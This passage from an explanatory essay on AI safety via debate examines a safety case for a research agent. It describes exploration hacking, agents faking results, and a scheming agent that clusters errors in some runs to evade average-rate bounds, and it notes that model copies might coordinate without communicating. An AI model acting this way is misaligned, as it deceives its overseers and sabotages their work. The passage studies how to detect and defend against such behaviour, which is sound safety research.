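A population can contain every lie that training could find and still lack lies that the deployed system can find, partly because the deployed system may use more computation per answer. Suppose a model produces a particular winning lie once in 100,000 answers. A training run that samples 10,000 relevant answers has about a 10% chance of producing it. If the deployed system writes 1,000 candidate answers to each question and submits the one a judge model rates highest, it could submit the lie on about 1% of questions.

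The model may also improve after deployment. Buhl and colleagues raise this as a possible objection to their own argument, since continued training could give the model access to more harmful actions and let it do serious damage in fewer steps. In the earlier example with weak searches, improving only the answerer's search turned an honest answerer into one that always lied.

Developers can reduce this gap by testing with at least as much computation per answer as the deployed system will use, and by repeating the tests whenever that amount or the model changes. The critic also has to improve, because finding a new lie in a test is of limited use if no critic can learn to expose it.

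### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues apply their argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
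2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The first claim amounts to low exploitability in the full game. As evidence that training can reach such an equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can efficiently solve certain games in table form. They call this evidence weak because debate isn't such a game. They expect exploration hacking to be the main reason training might not reach one, but describe this as mostly a hunch. Training could also get stuck at a local optimum without any strategic behaviour by the model.

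The case therefore needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the models aren't giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. In the earlier notation, a developer needs upper bounds on ε₁ and ε₂, the errors in the two players' best responses. Buhl and colleagues say they "do not currently know how to get robust exploration guarantees" and strongly expect to need new techniques for examining models from the inside.

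Their other ideas would give weaker evidence. One is to train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. It would have to learn from strategies that earlier searches found, so it could be wrong about a kind of lie those searches missed. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and treat the best as the minimum that training should have found. This could expose a model that is holding back, but the minimum would be too low if the trusted model missed the lie.

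Buhl and colleagues are still optimistic, partly because the problem is well defined. A developer only has to decide whether a model is missing out on reward, not whether it is scheming. They also called for deliberately built examples of exploration hacking to test remedies on, and Jang and colleagues have since provided some.

### Training Bob while Alice stays fixed

Buhl and colleagues also propose a test that developers could already run, which is to freeze Alice, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls. If it doesn't fall much, they would take this as evidence that Alice wasn't exploration hacking.

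This is half of the exploitability test with trained attackers. The fall in Alice's reward is a lower bound on what Bob could gain by switching to a best response. A large fall could mean that Alice avoided a better strategy or that Bob failed to use a good counterargument.

The test doesn't measure what Alice could gain by switching, which is what she would be hiding by avoiding a winning lie. In our example, an honest answerer passes the test however long the checker trains, even if the checker never looks for D. To find D, we would have to freeze the checker and train the answerer.

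Passing also doesn't show that Alice is honest. If the answerer always tells lie D, its reward stays at 1 unless the extra training leads the checker to check d. A lie like E, which no check can expose, would pass even if the search were perfect.

A developer who plans to rely on the critic needs both tests, with different starting models where possible. In Buhl and colleagues' proposal, one system plays both debaters during training. If it avoids telling a lie as Alice, it may also avoid exposing that lie as Bob, and further reinforcement learning might not change either behavior. Training the attacker on supervised examples first would make the test depend less on what the system explores.

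### Adding lies by hand and searching for new ones

If developers know of a lie that training misses, they can add it to the population themselves without affecting double oracle's guarantee. Such lies could come from human red-teamers, older models or written examples.

There is good evidence that supervised examples teach behaviour that reinforcement learning misses. Some comes from the results on distillation and exploration hacking, and some from Wu and colleagues, who trained the same base model on the same data in both ways. Supervised training kept or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On one test, reinforcement learning solved more questions in a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised training solved more within 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

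Adding a lie to the answerer's population can backfire if the critic can't learn to answer it. If the checker can't find check d, adding D produces an answerer who always lies. Developers should therefore supply the correct verdict with each lie and, if possible, an explanation of the flaw. Even then, the method covers only lies that someone has thought of and others similar enough for the critic to recognise.

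A model can be trained in a sneaky role, as in checkability training, to search for new dishonest strategies. The role gives it a reason to look for lies even when honesty would win just as often, so it helps against lies that ordinary training wouldn't favor over honesty. But the role depends on known answers, and a model that avoids certain lies in ordinary training might also avoid them in this role.

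Stronger attackers help most when the original search was too small or the deployed model has more computing power than the search did. They don't help the judge evaluate an obfuscated argument and might only produce such arguments more often. The developer would then have to change the protocol or give the judge better ways to check claims.

Online training continues during deployment, so it can respond to lies that appear only then. In Buhl and colleagues' scheme, debates evaluate every answer or action, and the company retrains the models at regular intervals. The model can repeat a new lie until the next update, and the update helps only if the debate exposes the lie. How much this matters depends on how much damage the model can do in the meantime.

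### When single errors cost little

The optimists' reply is that a system doesn't need to be perfectly honest if it takes many errors to cause serious harm. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. If debate could train the system to an error rate of at most ε′, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most proportional to

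ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term comes from the delay before retraining, and the second from errors that remain. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignoring the constant, the average loss per decision is 0.11 after a million decisions and 0.011 after 10 billion. The average loss from the delay shrinks over time, but the remaining errors still add 0.01 per decision.

For research sabotage, Buhl and colleagues ask how many bad actions the agent would need. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 1%, or 10 errors per run, and sabotage needs 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, 50 in one run would be extraordinarily unlikely. But a scheming agent could keep the same average by making 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the rest, so the average alone only guarantees that the chance of sabotage is at most 20%. Resetting the datacentre makes coordination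 across runs harder, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

A checker model would also debate the finished paper several times, and the paper would be used only if it passed every time. If each check independently missed a false result 10% of the time, all five of five checks would miss one false result in 100,000. But if a false result depends on a flaw that the debaters can't find, all five checks could miss it for the same reason.

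The low-stakes argument can hold even with a fairly large error rate, provided the developer has a reliable upper bound on it. That bound must come from the first two claims, so the argument still depends on exploration guarantees and on a protocol that scores lies correctly. If one error could be catastrophic, even a small, proven error rate wouldn't be enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to proposed actions before the system carries them out, but they don't expect this to fully solve the high-stakes problem.
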